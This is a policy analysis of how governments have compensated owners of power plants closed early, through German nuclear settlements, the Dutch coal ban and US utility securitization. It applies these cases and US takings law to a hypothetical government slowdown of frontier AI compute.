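The unusable allowances came to between 81 and 88 TWh, less than a twentieth of the canceled extension. Parliament could extend the lives of some plants, guarantee the companies a fair sale of their allowances, or pay them. Any payment had to be adequate but did not have to match the full value of the loss. The court also ruled out paying twice, once for an unusable allowance and again for the owner's investment in using it.

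### A first attempt at compensation fails

Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018. Vattenfall challenged it, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in the company's favor in 2020. The law was to take effect only when the European Commission approved it or gave a binding statement that it did not need approval. Germany had obtained only an informal letter from Commission officials. The court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) explains that this letter was not binding, so the law had never taken effect.

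The law would not have solved the problem anyway. It required companies to try to sell their unused allowances on adequate terms before claiming compensation, but they could not know in advance which terms they had to accept. The court explained in its press release *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that a company might lose out by taking a low offer or get nothing by refusing it. The law was also too vague about how to divide the compensation for plants that two companies owned together.

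E.ON and EnBW were the only likely buyers, and E.ON had most of the buying power. Vattenfall complained that E.ON could largely dictate the price, and that the €27.83 per megawatt-hour the two had agreed under the 2018 law was never adequate. AI companies could face the same problem if a government told them to resell their chips and offered to cover only the shortfall, because a few large cloud companies might be the only buyers for a big cluster after a ban on frontier training.

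### The claim under the Energy Charter Treaty

In May 2012, without waiting for the German courts to rule, Vattenfall brought a claim against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy sector. The treaty lets these investors sue a government before a panel of arbitrators, a procedure known as investor-state arbitration. Vattenfall's panel sat under the rules of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Vattenfall alleged, among other things, that Germany had unlawfully expropriated its investments, treated it unfairly and discriminated against it.

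The Constitutional Court and the arbitrators treated the loss differently. The court examined the owners' rights in particular plants and left the amount of compensation to parliament, while the arbitrators had to consider a claim for damages. *A Battle on Two Fronts* (Páez-Salgado, 2021) describes Germany's objection that Vattenfall had inflated this claim by using prices from before the phase-out. Germany also objected that Vattenfall was claiming as an investor in a whole energy company rather than as the owner of individual plants.

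Both sides complicated the case. ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021) records 47 procedural orders and two attempts to disqualify arbitrators. Vattenfall sold allowances several times and reduced its claim accordingly. By April 2021, Germany had spent €25.5 million on its defense, including €10.7 million on lawyers and €8.8 million on forensic accountants, according to a report to parliament by the environment ministry, BMU (2021).

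The arbitrators wrote that the dispute was about whether owners should receive compensation when a democratic decision closes their plants before the end of their economic life, not about whether Germany should have nuclear power. The two sides suspended the case in March 2021, and it ended that November, with each side paying its own costs and half the costs of the tribunal. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, a record kept by the UN's trade and development body, confirms that the case ended before any decision on liability. The case therefore set no precedent on whether the treaty requires payment for a phase-out.

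### What the companies received

The German government announced the settlement in March 2021. The companies agreed to end all their cases over the phase-out and bring no new ones, according to the government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*.

| Company | For unusable allowances | For investments after the 2010 vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | none | €1,425 million |
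| RWE | €860 million | €20 million | €880 million |
| EnBW | none | €80 million | €80 million |
| E.ON (through its subsidiary PreussenElektra) | none | €42.5 million | €42.5 million |
| All four | €2,285 million | €142.5 million | €2,427.5 million |

RWE's €860 million was entirely for Mülheim-Kärlich. BMU's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, a summary of the terms, gives the price of an unusable allowance as €33.22 per megawatt-hour. The state paid Vattenfall that price for 35.3 TWh. Vattenfall sold another 13 TWh to E.ON for €13.92 per megawatt-hour, or €181 million, and the state paid the rest of the €33.22. In total, Vattenfall received about €1.61 billion from the state and E.ON.

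To reach €33.22, officials estimated how much profit a typical operator would have made on the missing electricity. They used market prices for power and the costs of a real nuclear plant, and converted the profits into present value. After tax, the price was €23.25. Germany therefore paid for forgone profits rather than book value, although the court had allowed it to pay less than full value. BMU told parliament in its report that the sum did not exceed what the constitution required, but the calculation it described included no deduction to reflect the court's allowance. The government was stricter about devalued investments, paying half of the roughly €280 million that the companies had requested under the 2018 law.

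### Did Germany pay too much?

The environmental group BUND called the compensation much too high, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. Juan Carlos Boué, a lawyer who works on arbitration, argued that Germany paid after learning that Vattenfall had lost its leverage. In 2018 the European Court of Justice had ruled against the arbitration clause in an investment treaty between two EU countries, because the clause let people outside the EU's court system interpret EU law. In March 2021, two days before Germany announced the settlement, an adviser to the court argued that the same reasoning applied to the Energy Charter Treaty. If the adviser was right, Vattenfall might have won an award that it could not enforce.

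The European Court of Justice ruled that September that the treaty's arbitration clause does not apply between an EU country and an investor from another EU country. The ruling weakened Vattenfall's position but did not make an award worthless. ICSID members outside the EU also have to enforce ICSID awards, so Vattenfall could have tried to collect from German assets in those countries.

The government replied that it had paid far less than the companies wanted. Jochen Flasbarth, then state secretary in the environment ministry, stressed that the price was also well below the sum at stake in the arbitration. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, about 30% of its €4.7 billion claim. But this is weak evidence of a good deal, because a company can claim as much as it likes. Boué puts the claim at up to €7 billion and thinks Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if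 it had won. If Boué is right, Germany paid roughly what it would have owed if it had lost, with no discount for the chance that it would win.

BMU told parliament that the arbitration had no influence on the amount. RWE, a German company with no treaty claim before the tribunal, received the same price per megawatt-hour as Vattenfall, which supports BMU's statement. But the government could hardly have paid RWE less after the court had objected to unequal treatment, so pressure from the arbitration might have raised both payments.

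Germany also had to compensate Vattenfall regardless of how the treaty claim ended. The amount depends on the price put on Vattenfall's 48.3 TWh of allowances. They would have been worth €1.34 billion at the €27.83 per MWh that Vattenfall had called inadequate. At the €13.92 per MWh that E.ON paid, they would have been worth only €670 million, although the court had found that E.ON's buying power kept prices down. Vattenfall accepted the €1.61 billion, which its *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* describes as "a conservative implementation of the court decisions". Germany may well have paid several hundred million euros more than it had to, but it could not have avoided paying a large sum.

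### The Dutch coal ban

The Netherlands mostly gave coal owners time instead of money. A law passed in December 2019 bans burning coal for electricity, but it allowed the newest plants to continue until the end of 2029. Their owners could close them or convert them to another fuel, such as biomass. RWE and Uniper, another German power company, had opened large Dutch coal plants only a few years earlier, and the law provided them no compensation. Vattenfall received €52.5 million for Hemweg, an older plant in Amsterdam that had to stop burning coal almost immediately.

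RWE and Uniper sued in the Dutch courts and began arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty. Páez-Salgado notes that ICSID registered RWE's claim in February 2021, while Vattenfall's was still pending. The District Court of The Hague rejected the companies' claims in November 2022. It accepted that the ban interfered with their property, but found that when they decided to build the plants, they could have foreseen action against carbon emissions. It also considered the long transition, which gave them time to earn money from the plants and adapt them.

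Neither arbitration produced a ruling on whether the Netherlands owed anything. In 2022, Uniper agreed to drop its claim as a condition of a rescue by the German government. RWE dropped its claim after Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that EU investors could not bring such cases against EU countries.

The Dutch and German judges applied different laws but considered similar facts. Both accepted that a government may end a lawful business for the public good, and both asked what the owners had reason to expect. The Dutch companies had no promise that they could burn coal beyond 2030, whereas the German nuclear operators had one in their 2002 allowances. Even so, the German operators were owed money only where Germany broke that promise or encouraged investment and then changed course.

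### Which promises would count for AI?

These cases do not settle what any government would owe the owners of AI compute. The Energy Charter Treaty covers energy, so it would not protect a data center as such, and US courts apply their own tests for a taking. But the German rulings suggest how a government could avoid taking on debts before a slowdown begins.

General encouragement would probably not create a duty to pay in Germany, since even a coalition agreement was not enough. A law that guaranteed a data center the right to train models for ten years would be much riskier to reverse. Spending under an established legal procedure can also create a duty to pay. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court required compensation for offshore wind developers whose projects Germany had ended by changing the law, covering what they had spent on planning and investigating sites (*Constitutional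 complaints against the Offshore Wind Energy Act partially successful*, 2020).

A rule based on size is especially likely to treat owners unequally. Suppose a law closed every cluster of more than 100,000 chips, and one company had a single cluster of 110,000 while its rival had two of 90,000. The first company would lose its cluster and the rival would lose nothing, although the rival had more chips. A court might demand a good reason for that difference. If the government instead required both companies to cut their training by the same proportion, it would have less unequal treatment to justify. Ordering the owners to idle their chips would also be safer than taking the chips for public use, which would come much closer to expropriation.

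The Dutch solution, a ten-year transition, would be harder to copy for AI chips. Ten years is a substantial part of a coal plant's life but more than twice the four years over which some owners write off their chips. A transition long enough for owners to recover their costs would leave today's chips running until they were nearly obsolete. A government could instead ban purchases of new chips and let the existing ones wear out. This would require little compensation, but the slowdown would take years to have its full effect.

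## How does securitization pay for a power plant that closes early, and could it work for AI?

Germany paid its coal and nuclear operators with public money. In the United States, an electric utility's customers usually pay for a plant that closes early. The *Electricity Affordability Toolkit* (2025) from RMI, a US nonprofit that promotes clean energy, counts 13 states where they can do so through securitization. Under this method, low-interest bonds repay the utility at once, and customers pay off the bonds over many years through an unavoidable charge on their electricity bills.

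### Why a utility resists closing a plant

A regulated utility usually has a monopoly in its area, and in exchange a state commission sets its prices. *Using Securitization to Unlocking Benefits for Customers, Utilities, and the State Economy*, a policy paper on Missouri, compares what customers pay for a power plant to repayments on a loan. Customers cover the plant's running costs and gradually pay back what the utility invested, plus a return on the remaining balance. The paper puts that return at 10% to 11%, versus 4% to 5% on a typical loan.

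Closing a plant early puts both the balance and the return at risk. The commission may let the utility recover the balance within a few years, but this raises bills sharply and leaves the utility with nothing to earn a return on. If the utility instead keeps collecting over the original period, a later commission may cut the return because the closed plant no longer serves anyone. A utility can therefore earn more by running an old plant than by closing it, even when new plants would be cheaper for its customers.

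RMI's *Securitization in Action* estimates that customers still owed more than $100 billion for US coal plants in 2020, largely because utilities had spent heavily on pollution controls over the previous 15 years.

### From state law to bond payment

The process begins with a state law, because a regulator normally cannot bind its successors for 20 years. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Financing for certain storm and coal plant retirement recovery costs* is typical. The utility asks the state's Utilities Commission for a financing order, and the commission has 135 days to decide. It can issue the order only if it finds that customers will pay less than under the ordinary method. The order then creates a new kind of property, the right to collect a charge from every customer until the bonds are paid off.

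The utility sells this right to a separate company that it owns and has no other business. If the utility goes bankrupt, its other creditors cannot claim the money from the charge. The separate company sells bonds to investors and uses the proceeds to pay the utility. The utility then collects the charge and passes it on to the bondholders.

Customers must pay the charge even if they switch to another electricity supplier. The utility recalculates the charge at least once a year, so if some customers move away or use less power, the others pay more. The commission may correct the arithmetic but cannot reopen the order. North Carolina also promises not to reduce the charge unless it fully compensates the bondholders. Rating agencies have given such bonds their top grade, AAA, although the state does not guarantee them.

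The utility recovers the rest of its investment immediately but gives up the return it would have earned over the plant's remaining life. It can invest the money in new plants that earn a return, which makes closure easier to accept.

### A $500 million example

Suppose a plant closes with $500 million still unpaid and 20 years left to collect it. The equal yearly payment that clears this debt is $500 million × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻²⁰), where r is the interest rate. At a 9% return, customers pay about $54.8 million a year. With bonds at 4.5%, they pay about $38.4 million, which saves them $16.3 million a year.

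Utilities normally recover the same amount of the original investment each year and earn a return on the remaining balance, so the bill starts high and falls as the balance shrinks. *Utility Securitization to the Rescue* (Fichera, 2021) contrasts this declining bill with the level payments on bonds.

| Repaying $500 million over 20 years | First year | Last year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method at 9% | $70.0 million | $27.3 million | $973 million |
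| Level payments at 9% | $54.8 million | $54.8 million | $1,095 million |
| Bonds at 4.5% | $38.4 million | $38.4 million | $769 million |

Bonds save customers $31.6 million in the first year compared with the ordinary method, but cost them more in each of the last five years, including about $11 million more in the final year.

Customers repay the full $500 million in every case. They save because bondholders accept a lower return than the utility's investors, which they do because customers have taken over most of the risk. Under the ordinary method, shareholders could lose money if a commission cut the return on the closed plant. Once the financing order takes effect, customers owe the money whatever happens. Part of the $16.3 million therefore compensates customers for a risk that shareholders used to bear.

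Shareholders' loss depends on what else they could do with the money. If they can earn 9% elsewhere at similar risk, getting $500 million back leaves them no worse off. If they would have accepted 7%, payments of $54.8 million a year were worth $580 million to them, and securitization costs them $80 million.

### Four closures

Duke Energy Florida used the method for Crystal River, a nuclear plant that was damaged in 2009 and closed for good in 2013 because repairs were too expensive. The law firm Akin Gump reports that the state approved about $1.313 billion of bonds. Regulators expected customers to pay $1.823 billion over 20 years, instead of $2.531 billion under the ordinary method. Duke sold the bonds in 2016 at only 2.72% interest.

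Consumers Energy asked the Michigan Public Service Commission (2020) to let it recover $702.8 million for two coal units at its Karn plant. A consumer group argued for a smaller sum, and the commission approved $677.7 million of book value plus $10.6 million of other costs (Daily Energy Insider, *Michigan PSC approves low-interest securitization bonds for Consumers Energy*). The company eventually sold $646 million of bonds (Consumers Energy, *Form 8-K*, 2023).

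Consumers Energy had predicted a saving of $126 million. The company's testimony presents this as the total saving in present value, although the Citizens Utility Board of Michigan's *Consumers Energy's Application for a Financing Order Approving the Securitization of Costs* describes it as a yearly figure. The company made the prediction in 2020, when interest rates were very low, but by June 2023 an Indiana utility was paying about 5.1% on similar bonds, according to CenterPoint Energy's *SIGECO Securitization I, LLC 2023 Securitization Bonds*. Replacing Consumers Energy's 7.40% cost of capital with a 5.1% bond would save about $9.5 million a year on $646 million over eight years. At Duke's 2.72%, the saving would be twice as large.

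Public Service Company of New Mexico (PNM) closed its San Juan coal plant in 2022. Regulators had authorized up to $360.1 million of bonds two years earlier, according to the New Mexico Attorney General's *Unopposed Joint Motion for Abeyance and Remand to Implement Settlement* (2023). State law required PNM to spend some of the proceeds on helping workers and the local community, and PNM paid about $40 million for this in advance.

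But PNM did not sell the bonds when the plant closed. It kept collecting a return of about 10% from customers, according to the Sierra Club Rio Grande Chapter's *ETA credits lighten PNM bills for 2024*. Regulators ordered the company to credit customers with the savings they were missing, and PNM appealed. In a 2023 settlement, PNM agreed to give customers $115 million in credits and to cap the bonds' interest rate at 5.5%, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *$115M settlement with PNM approved by the Public Regulation Commission*. PNM then sold $343.2 million of bonds. A 10% return on that sum exceeds 5.5% interest by about $15 million a year, which gave the company a good reason to wait.

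The Missouri utility Empire District Electric had already closed its Asbury coal plant when it applied to securitize the remaining balance. It also asked for $221.6 million to cover costs from a 2021 winter storm, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. RMI estimated that bonds would save customers $25 million on Asbury. The utility and the state's consumer advocate challenged the amount regulators allowed for the plant, but a Missouri court upheld it in 2023.

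These cases show that the method works, but states had not used it much for coal by 2022. RMI found that the ten states with suitable laws had nearly 50 GW of coal capacity, of which utilities had retired and securitized only 2.7 GW. Owners had proposed the same for another 13 GW.

### Should owners share the loss?

The North Carolina General Assembly's *House Bill 951* (2021) required regulators to securitize 50% of the remaining book value of the state's less efficient coal plants. The law let owners recover the other half through ordinary rates, normally with a return. In the $500 million example, customers would pay $27.4 million a year for the half earning a 9% return and $19.2 million a year for the half in bonds, or $46.6 million in total.

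A 2025 law raised the share that utilities could put into bonds to 100%, which would lower the yearly cost to $38.4 million. Owners recover the full book value under either the old or new rule, but they profit less under the new one because they no longer earn a return on half of that value.

States differ more in what they add or subtract. New Mexico's law covers the whole unpaid investment, plus the cost of dismantling the plant and cleaning up the site. North Carolina subtracts insurance payments, tax benefits and government grants. A commission can also reject part of a claim, as Michigan's did with the Karn plant.

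Some environmental advocates think owners should bear much more of the loss, and see securitization as a bailout for companies that invested unwisely in coal. Shareholders also earned a high return for years, partly to compensate them for the risk of losing money. If customers then cover the whole loss, customers are paying for a risk that shareholders never really took. If the owners absorbed a quarter of the $500 million, the customers' yearly charge would fall to $28.8 million.

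Defenders reply that regulators approved the investments. Chris Hansen, a Colorado legislator who sponsored a securitization bill, told Utility Dive that if shareholders had to absorb the remaining cost, the state would face a lawsuit it would probably lose, and coal plants could stay open as a result. Ron Lehr, a former chair of Colorado's utility commission, warned that investors would eventually stop funding utilities that had to take such losses. Travis Kavulla, who once chaired Montana's commission, considers the lost return a real penalty in itself.

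That penalty may be small if the utility can reinvest the money at a similar return. Still, most utilities in 2019 preferred accelerated depreciation to bonds, so they evidently thought bonds would cost them something. Under accelerated depreciation, customers repay the balance over a few years while the utility keeps earning a return on what remains.

The case for full repayment is strongest when a regulator approved the particular investment as prudent, meaning reasonable given what the utility knew at the time. In that case, the utility invested under public supervision and accepted a limit on its profits, while the owner of an AI data center has usually done neither.

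### What AI companies lack

Merchant power companies, which sell electricity in competitive markets and bear the loss if a plant fails, are a closer comparison for AI than regulated utilities. Mike O'Boyle of the climate think tank Energy Innovation told Utility Dive that securitization does not work well for merchant companies, because no group of customers has to repay the bonds.

AI companies have the same problem. Their customers can move to a rival, run a freely available model on their own machines or stop using AI. Households cannot give up electricity so easily, and Consumers Energy wrote off only 0.34% of what it billed for the Karn charge in the first part of 2026, according to its *Monthly Servicer's Certificate* (2026).

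The lack of a regulated return matters even more, because without one there is no existing bill for bonds to reduce. When a utility closes a plant, its customers may already owe $54.8 million a year, and bonds reduce that to $38.4 million. When an AI data center closes, the public owes its owner nothing unless a law or court requires payment. Paying $38.4 million a year would therefore be an entirely new cost, although cheap borrowing could still make a buyout less expensive.

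No regulator has checked whether AI companies spent their money prudently. Michigan's commission had supervised Consumers Energy's accounts for years, and it still approved $14.5 million less than the company requested for Karn. An agency valuing an AI cluster would have to choose a depreciation schedule and decide whether to repay an owner who bought scarce chips at inflated prices.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than power plants. Repaying $500 million over four years at 4.5% would cost $139 million a year. Repaying it over 20 years would lower that to $38.4 million a year, but the public would keep paying for 16 years after the owner had expected to replace the chips.

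### What could replace the customer charge

A government could tax AI services and use the revenue to repay the bonds. If taxable sales were $1 billion a year, a levy of 3.8% would cover the $38.4 million. But if half of those sales moved to foreign providers or to models that people run themselves, the levy would have to rise to 7.7%, which would drive away more customers. Utility bonds rely on the same kind of adjustment, but few people leave the grid when the charge rises.

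Investors would want a higher interest rate for taking this risk. At 7%, the yearly payment on $500 million rises to $47.2 million, and at 9% it is back to $54.8 million. The government could guarantee the bonds to keep the rate down, but taxpayers would then bear the risk.

A tax on new chips would be even less reliable, because a slowdown might limit their sale. The stricter the limit, the less money the tax would raise. The government would also have a financial reason to let companies buy more chips. An annual fee on chips already in use would avoid these problems at first. Owners who keep operating would help pay those who close, which could be fair because the remaining owners might gain from having fewer competitors. But if the government also banned new chips, the fee would raise less each year as the old ones wore out. The bonds would then have to be repaid sooner, with high yearly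 payments.

General taxes would be the most dependable source of money. A national government could borrow in its own name, usually at a low interest rate, without a separate company or a special charge. Government borrowing would also better suit the scale of the task. US utilities had sold only $50.9 billion of securitization bonds by 2019, less than a tenth of what the largest technology companies now spend on computing clusters in a year. But it would be harder politically, because the cost would appear openly in the budget and fall partly on people who do not use AI. Lenders would also charge more if the payments depended on a yearly vote, since a future legislature might refuse them.

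With any of these sources, lenders would still expect repayment if a later government ended the slowdown. The public could then be paying for closed data centers while their owners bought new chips. Governments could reduce this risk by repaying the bonds quickly or by paying owners in instalments for as long as they kept their capacity closed. Paying in instalments would lose some of the advantage of securitization, because owners would no longer get all their money at once.

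### Conditions worth copying

An AI buyout could still adopt some rules from utility law. Michigan, for example, requires a utility to use the proceeds of securitization to repay lenders or shareholders. A similar rule would suit the smaller cloud companies that borrowed against their chips, since their lenders would have first claim on the money anyway. It would also stop those companies from spending the payment directly on new hardware.

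Owners will not necessarily close their facilities just because financing is available. North Carolina lets utilities decide whether to issue bonds, and Duke now wants to keep two of its coal plants in the state running until 2040, according to Business North Carolina (2026). PNM closed its San Juan coal plant but delayed issuing the bonds. A law on AI compute would need a closing date and a way to check that the chips were out of use before the owner received the money.

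Securitization might work best for the power plants that supply AI. If a regulated utility built a plant for data centers and a slowdown closed the data centers, the utility could refinance its unpaid balance on the plant through ordinary securitization. The remaining customers would then pay for a plant they might not need. RMI notes that several states have exempted large new electricity users from charges for old plants because those users never benefited from them. Households could make the same argument about a plant built for data centers. Regulators could protect households by requiring data center owners to guarantee the plant's cost before construction starts.

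## Would the law require owners of AI compute to be paid?

In the United States, where most frontier compute is located, the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A cap on frontier training or a short pause would probably not count as a taking, so the owners would have no constitutional right to payment. If the government seized the chips, it would almost certainly have to pay for them.

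### Three tests for a taking

Judges first ask whether the government has physically taken the property. If it has, it must pay, however good its reasons. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 2015, concerned a federal program that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop free of charge to keep the market stable. The share was 47% in one season and 30% in the next. The Hornes refused, and the government fined them the raisins' market value of about $484,000, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The government argued that growers kept a right to any profit from the raisins it sold, although there was no profit in one of the two years. The Court ruled for the Hornes, holding that the Constitution protects movable property from seizure just as it protects land. But it added that a limit on raisin production might cost growers just as much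 without being a taking.

An owner who keeps the property can still claim a taking if a rule leaves it with no economic use. David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two lots near a South Carolina beach, where he planned to build houses. Two years later the state banned building there. A trial court found the lots worthless and awarded him about $1.23 million, but the state's highest court reversed the award because the ban prevented serious public harm. In 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because lawmakers can describe almost any restriction as preventing harm. The state can avoid paying for a total loss only if the owner never had the right to use the land in that way.

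This rule is narrow. It does not cover a 95% loss in value, and the justices suggested that it might not cover movable goods, because their owners should know that a new regulation could make the goods worthless.

For everything else, courts use a balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about a railroad company that could not build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They weigh the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. An action that resembles a seizure counts against the government more than one that spreads burdens across the economy. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, calls the meaning of this last factor "often mysterious". No formula sets how much each factor counts, so the results are hard to predict.

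### A cap on frontier training

Under a cap, owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them, so a court would probably apply the balancing test. In the earlier example, a facility that would have earned 60 was worth 25 under the rule, a loss of 58%.

In 1877 Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, for $10,000. Four years later the state banned making alcoholic drinks for ordinary sale, and the building was worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose, according to the agreed trial facts reprinted by the U.S. Supreme Court. Mugler kept brewing and was fined $100. He argued that Kansas had taken his property without paying him, but he lost by eight votes to one, according to the case summary *Mugler v Kansas*.

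Judges at the time disagreed about this. A year earlier, a federal judge had ruled that Kansas could not ban a lawful business without compensation, according to Oxford University Press' *State of Kansas v. Walruff*. A state judge who rejected that view asked whether Kansas would also have to buy gambling houses before it could close them.

*Mugler* helps the government less than it might seem, because until 1922 the Court required payment only for direct seizures, so Mugler had little chance of winning. But the case still gives the government some support, because the Court relied on it in 1958 to hold that losing the most profitable use of a property is not necessarily enough for a taking.

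The owners' expectations are harder to assess. AI companies have warned about the dangers of their own products, and in June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI asked Congress for more safeguards. Anyone who bought chips after that would find it hard to claim that regulation was a surprise. Investors would reply that they expected safety rules, not a ban on the most valuable use of their hardware. If a cap affected only two or three companies, investors could also argue that the government had singled them out.

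Whether the law requires payment could depend on what a court counts as the property. Suppose a company owns ten equally valuable data centers and a cap makes one of them worthless. The company has lost all of that site's value but only 10% of the value of its data centers. In land cases, the Supreme Court looks at "the parcel as a whole" rather than only the part a rule affects. For AI, the whole could be the chips, the building or the entire campus, and the land cases do not settle which.

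### A temporary pause

In October 1942 the War Production Board, which directed the US wartime economy, ordered nonessential gold mines to close within 60 days so that their miners and machinery could move to copper mines and other essential work. The order lasted almost 33 months. Six mining companies sued and won in a lower court, and the government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The Court reasoned that the government had never occupied the mines and had no use for the gold. It also considered a temporary loss of income insignificant next to the lives and freedom that other people had lost in the war. A government that paused AI in peacetime could not make that comparison.

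A peacetime precedent comes from Lake Tahoe, where a planning agency stopped almost all building on environmentally sensitive land for 32 months while it drew up a new plan. Some 400 owners of vacant lots sued, arguing that they had lost all use of their land during that time. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The majority reasoned that a temporary ban cannot make land worthless, because the value returns when the ban ends. It also worried that a duty to pay would push officials to rush their planning. It rejected any fixed time limit, but accepted that bans longer than a year may deserve "special skepticism".

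Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented. By his count, the owners had been unable to build for almost six years, and the government would have had to pay if it had leased their land for that long.

The majority's reasoning fits the land under a data center much better than the chips inside it. A 32-month shutdown would use up two-thirds of a chip's four-year life, and the owner could not recover that value. Lot owners at Lake Tahoe also waited an average of 25 years between buying land and building a home, whereas chip owners expect to use their chips immediately. A complete shutdown lasting several years could therefore be a taking even though the building ban was not. A three-month shutdown would probably not be a taking, because it would use up only about 6% of the chips' life. A longer pause that stopped only training would probably not be one either, because the chips could keep earning money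 from existing models.

### Lawsuits over data center moratoriums

Local governments are already defending limits on new construction. On November 3, 2026, voters favored restricting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters approved a ban on data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis was already building a data center ten times that size and had spent more than $42 million. It sued the city nine days after the vote.

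Prologis argues that it has a vested right to finish its project, meaning that the city cannot apply a new rule once it has approved the project and the owner has spent heavily on it. The law firm Vorys says that some states protect a developer once it submits a complete application, while others require both an approval and substantial spending. Vorys adds that a moratorium might be a taking even if the developer has no vested right.

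Developers can claim far more than they have spent. After Hill County became the first county in Texas to adopt a data center moratorium, RCM Hill brought what K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes as a $100 million takings-based claim. The company had spent just over $1 million obtaining the land, according to Lakelander's *developer sues over data center moratorium* (2026). WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that the county repealed the moratorium after two weeks and that RCM Hill dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

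That case depended partly on whether a Texas county has any power over zoning. In North Carolina, a developer that says it spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project is relying on a county permit. In California, another developer disputes that an emergency justified Imperial County's moratorium. A company in Georgia wants $30 million from DeKalb County because officials allegedly promised that it could build, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026). According to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one suit partly because the company was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had, although it may be able to file again.

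These cases offer only limited guidance on a national slowdown, because Congress does not depend on a county's zoning powers and a vested right under state law would not stop it from passing a stricter federal law. But permits and spending could still help an owner show reasonable expectations under the balancing test. The length of a federal ban would matter too. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop all new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Since nobody knows when that would be, owners of half-finished sites could argue that the ban was not temporary.

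### Moving chips into monitored sites

A government might order owners to move their chips to places where inspectors can check how the chips are used. If owners could choose among approved sites and keep running their own work, the order would resemble an ordinary safety rule, and the owners would probably have to pay for the move themselves.

Government control over the chips would change this. Some of the raisins in the *Horne* case never left the warehouse where the crop was processed, but officials decided what would happen to them, and the Court treated that as a physical taking. An agency that controlled access to a data center and decided which jobs its chips could run would be in a similar position.

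Requiring an owner to accept even a small device may be a taking. In 1982 the Court held that New York had to compensate a landlord for making her accept a cable television box on her roof. A compulsory monitoring device in a data center might also require payment, though perhaps not much. Inspections are easier to defend because the Court said in 2021 that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings.

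The government could instead require a license for frontier training and make monitored storage a condition of getting one. In a 1984 case involving the chemical company Monsanto, the Court let regulators demand confidential data from pesticide makers in return for permission to sell their products. It later refused to apply that reasoning to the Hornes' raisins, because pesticides are dangerous and raisins are "a healthy snack". Officials would compare frontier training to pesticides. Companies would answer that running their own computers is a basic use of property, so the government cannot treat it as a privilege to grant in return for monitored storage.

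### Seizing or destroying chips

Taking chips from their owners would be a physical taking even if the government later returned them. In 1943 federal officials seized a coal mine and ran it temporarily to prevent a strike. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1951 that the owner was entitled to compensation, unlike the owners of the gold mines that only had to close. A president would also need permission from Congress to seize data centers. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Court struck down President Truman's 1952 order taking over steel mills because Congress had not authorized it.

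Compensation is usually the property's market value at the time of the taking, so the government could owe less if it capped training before taking a facility. If buyers share the owner's forecast, the facility in the earlier example would sell for 60 before the cap and 25 afterward. Its book value of 40 would not affect the payment in either case.

| Government action | Owner's loss | Probable legal debt |
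|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | 35 | 0 |
| Seizure without a cap | 60 | 60 |
| Cap, followed by seizure | 60 | 25 |

Owners would object to the last result. They could argue that the cap and the seizure were a single plan, and that the government should not profit from a fall in value it had caused. Courts already ignore increases in land prices that come from speculation about what the government will pay, and owners would want them to ignore the decrease caused by the cap too.

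Taking only some of a company's chips might make the rest more valuable. Three justices in *Horne* thought the government might be able to subtract such a benefit from the compensation it owed, since removing some raisins from the market was meant to raise the price of the others. The majority refused to subtract it.

Owners are less certain to be owed payment if the government destroys their chips than if it seizes them. During World War II, US forces destroyed private plants to keep them from an invading enemy. In a passage reprinted in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*, the Court later explained that the owners were not entitled to payment because the military had destroyed the plants rather than keeping them for its own use, and the plants had become a potential weapon for the invader. A government could make a similar argument about chips that it believed were about to produce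 a dangerous AI model. The argument would be much less convincing for a planned program to destroy chips that could safely serve existing customers.

If the government ordered owners to destroy their chips, whether it had to pay them would be a harder question, because it would acquire nothing. Officials could cite the Court's remark that regulation may make movable goods worthless. But the owners would lose the right to possess, use or sell their chips, just as the Hornes lost those rights to their raisins. A court would probably require payment outside a real emergency, though none of these cases settles the question.

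### Taking half the shares

On June 2, 2026, Sanders also announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A public fund would hold the shares, vote on company decisions and pay dividends to Americans. Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's books, art and computer code, mostly without permission or payment.

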